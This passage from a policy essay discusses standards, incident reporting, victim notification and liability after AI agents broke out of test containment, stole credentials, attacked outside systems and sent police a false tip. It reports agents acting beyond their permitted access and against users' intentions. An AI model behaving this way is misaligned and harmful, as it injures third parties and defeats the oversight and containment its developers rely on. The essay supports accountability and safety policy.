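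An industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum could merge those rules into one set. Its members know the systems well and may be willing to tell each other about failures they would not publish. But a body that depends on its members' cooperation would find it hard to punish one of them or to reveal an incident that a member wants to keep quiet.

Formal standards bodies such as ISO, which writes international standards by consensus, have the widest reach, and auditors can check companies against their standards. But these bodies work slowly, and security practices can change quickly. OpenAI's defenses changed substantially between July and October, and NIST, NSA and CISA expect new technical solutions to keep changing how organizations carry out the agencies' advice. A formal standard would therefore suit requirements that change slowly, such as testing the isolation before every run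 and naming a person who can stop the run, better than it would suit software specifications.

Insurers could charge less for cover, or refuse it, depending on an evaluator's precautions. Hoefer expects incident reports to show insurers which controls reduce risk, but so far they have few incidents to learn from. An insurer also has little reason to care about harm its client won't have to pay for, so insurance can reinforce a liability rule but can't replace one.

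Government institutes have much of the developers' expertise but not the developers' commercial interests. But they lack authority, since AISI gets models through voluntary agreements and NIST's advice is optional. They also have no power to inspect companies abroad, though the existing network of institutes from nine countries and the EU could agree on a common standard.

Only legislators can compel a developer or evaluator that doesn't want to cooperate. Their definitions have been too narrow so far, partly because they wrote them before these incidents. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving an agency limited power to revise reporting rules as evidence accumulates. That power would let an institute's technical advice gain legal force without a new statute each time the technology changes. They also want the rules to focus more on unreleased models, which may be more capable than the public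 ones and run with fewer safeguards.

Borders would still be a problem, but a smaller one than they seem. The EU is already investigating an American developer. Arnold and Llerena point out that the AI Act lets European authorities share confidential information with countries outside the EU under suitable agreements, so several governments could use the findings of one investigation.

### AISI as a standard setter

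AISI's own incident weakens its claim to set standards for others, because AISI had chosen the open internet connection. Any rules it writes for test environments would also apply to its own tests, so it may be tempted to allow the practices it prefers. Developers might also take its advice on isolation less seriously after the incident.

AISI's response to the incident strengthens the case for giving it a role in setting standards. According to Out-Law, AISI briefed the National Cyber Security Centre and other authorities on the day it discovered the activity, and published its findings about a week later. The law firm Lowenstein notes that AISI also worked with GitHub to suspend the account involved, and warns that other organizations may lack similar ways to notify third parties. An institute that has dealt with the consequences of its own test knows things about containment that a committee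 without this experience might miss.

Disclosing the incident is evidence of AISI's honesty, though, not of its ability to design a secure network. The incident doesn't disqualify AISI from writing standards, but it is a strong reason to have someone else inspect AISI's tests regularly, not just after something goes wrong. The review AISI requested from METR could be a first step, but METR can't make AISI follow its recommendations.

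### Proposals for investigations and reports

In the week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic records of incidents and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, each investigation would first establish what the model did, under what conditions and with which safeguards active. It would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

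METR says investigators need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. It would also help to remove parts of the training data and see how the model changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests narrower early ones to establish basic facts. Investigators would have many incidents to study, since METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, had already documented 44 in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

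METR would be an obvious candidate to do the work it proposes, but the reasons for the proposal don't depend on who does it. A more serious difficulty is that companies decide how much access to grant. OpenAI, for example, kept the causes in training out of scope.

METR's proposal also concentrates on why the model misbehaved. Arnold and Llerena focus more on the company. They ask whether the test environment was adequately secured, how long detection took, how quickly the company warned those affected, and whether similar events should have alerted it earlier. Answering that last question in July would have required OpenAI to mention, in its first account, the message board that staff had seen in May and the alert of June 27. An investigation needs to ask both sets of questions, because either a training fault or a network fault can cause the next incident.

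On August 24, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, published Aalok Mehta's *Out of Bounds*, a paper on how the US government should respond when AI agents break out of containment. According to a summary by UDLAP, a Mexican university, *Out of Bounds* calls for enforceable containment standards, mandatory reporting of breaches during testing, and stronger requirements for evaluations. The federal guidance that followed in October covers many of the same topics, with the important difference that nobody can enforce it.

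In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien propose standard protocols for incidents with models that a company uses only internally. The protocols would specify what a report contains, who receives it and by when. They also want Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary framework for advanced models, to apply as soon as a company starts using a model internally. They suggest that it now covers models only before a planned release. This change would close a gap, because OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

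Proposals differ on how quickly a company should report an incident. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that companies report within 24 hours of discovery. It defines an incident as an event that weakens a claim in the developer's "national security case," a safety argument that the developer would prepare before public release. A model still in testing might not have such a case yet, so this scheme could miss security incidents in test environments.

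Arnold and Llerena would require rapid reports only for the most severe events. If reporting would interfere with responding to the event, a company could send a simple notice first and a full account later. This design is more practical because OpenAI needed weeks to reconstruct what had happened but could have sent a short notice within hours. In a statement from LawAI, the institute where both work, Arnold said that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and called for mandatory reporting backed by a power to investigate.

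Near-miss reports would add early warnings. NIST, NSA and CISA include them in their guidance, and they could cover problems like METR's faulty transcript viewer. But as Hoefer points out, a plaintiff or prosecutor can learn from a candid report what the company knew and when. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies submit anonymized, combined reports. That is reasonable for near-misses, but not for an incident with a victim, who needs to know whose model was responsible.

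### Who must tell a victim, and how soon

State and EU laws require reports to governments, but victims need the information more urgently because they may have to revoke stolen credentials or restore deleted records. Data breach laws mainly protect people whose personal data has leaked, and Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed none.

The federal guidance recommends coordinating with affected parties and giving outsiders a way to report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is at least partly fair, because the guidance is voluntary and victims can't make anyone follow it.

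A case from this fall shows why a deadline alone is not enough. OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, but told the government only a month later, by emailing a general public inbox. It has since apologized and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation. A deadline of 24 or 72 hours would have prevented most of that delay.

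A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would have done little to speed up notification in Philadelphia, where one of Anthropic's models sent the police a false tip in July. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the department in early October. The police criticized the delay of about two months, but most of it came before Anthropic knew about the tip. Such a deadline may even favor companies that monitor less closely, so companies that have to report incidents must also be required to monitor for them.

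When a developer and an evaluator work on the same test, each may hold part of the evidence of a break-in. Anthropic had the transcripts that revealed the break-ins, while Irregular ran the network and knew which other clients had used the same exercise. The simplest rule would require whoever discovers a break-in to tell the victim at once and inform the other party. If neither tells the victim, the developer should be held responsible, because it supplied the model and chose the evaluator.

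The first notice can be short, with only the time of the intrusion, the systems and credentials involved, and a contact. One day after the victim is identified is a realistic deadline. OpenAI warned Hugging Face on the day it found the stolen credentials. Anthropic began contacting victims four days after the first signs of internet access and could not reach one of them at first. A rule would have to allow for victims who are hard to reach, perhaps by letting a national cybersecurity agency pass on the message.

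### Who pays when the fault is shared

Criminal law offers little help to victims of attacks by AI systems. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization or exceeded their authorized access. Fischer and Presta conclude that when AI systems act by themselves, no one is clearly responsible, and that companies mostly bear no responsibility for these attacks.

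That is probably too pessimistic about civil claims. A victim who sues for negligence has to prove only that the developer or evaluator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the damage, not that anyone intended the break-in. Such a claim could still fail, since many courts restrict claims for purely financial losses. But developers now have a harder time arguing that they could not have foreseen the danger. Since July, every evaluator has known that a model under test may attack outsiders, and since October, American evaluators have had official advice on how to prevent it. Although the advice is voluntary, a court could treat it as evidence of what reasonable care involves.

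At a Senate hearing on September 30, lawmakers asked witnesses how liability could apply to developers (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). METR's president was among the witnesses (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

How to divide the cost between a developer and an evaluator has received much less attention. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but not those of third-party evaluators, among the questions for future work. The break-ins at Irregular's clients show how hard it can be to separate an evaluator's share from a developer's. Irregular left the network open and Anthropic didn't check it, so either company could have prevented the harm.

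The fairest arrangement for a victim would be to claim the full loss from the developer, which could then recover the evaluator's share under their contract. The victim usually can't see which setting failed or who was responsible for it. The developer also profits from the model, can insist on a network check before it grants access, and is more likely to be able to pay than a small evaluator. In AISI's case, the government should pay first, because AISI designed the test and chose the open connection.

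The main objection is that developers might respond by using fewer outside evaluators. They would still be liable for tests they ran themselves, but they would have more control over the risk. Legislators could reduce this incentive with a safe harbor, a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it follows approved practices. Safe harbors were among the topics of a panel recorded in CSIS's *Responding to AI Agent Containment Failures*.

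A safe harbor that also blocked victims' claims would shift the cost of a faulty test to people who never agreed to take part. A better rule would protect companies only from fines and punitive damages, and only if they had tested the isolation, monitored the run and notified the victim promptly. A company could then report its mistakes candidly without facing extra punishment, and the victim would still recover the cost of the damage.
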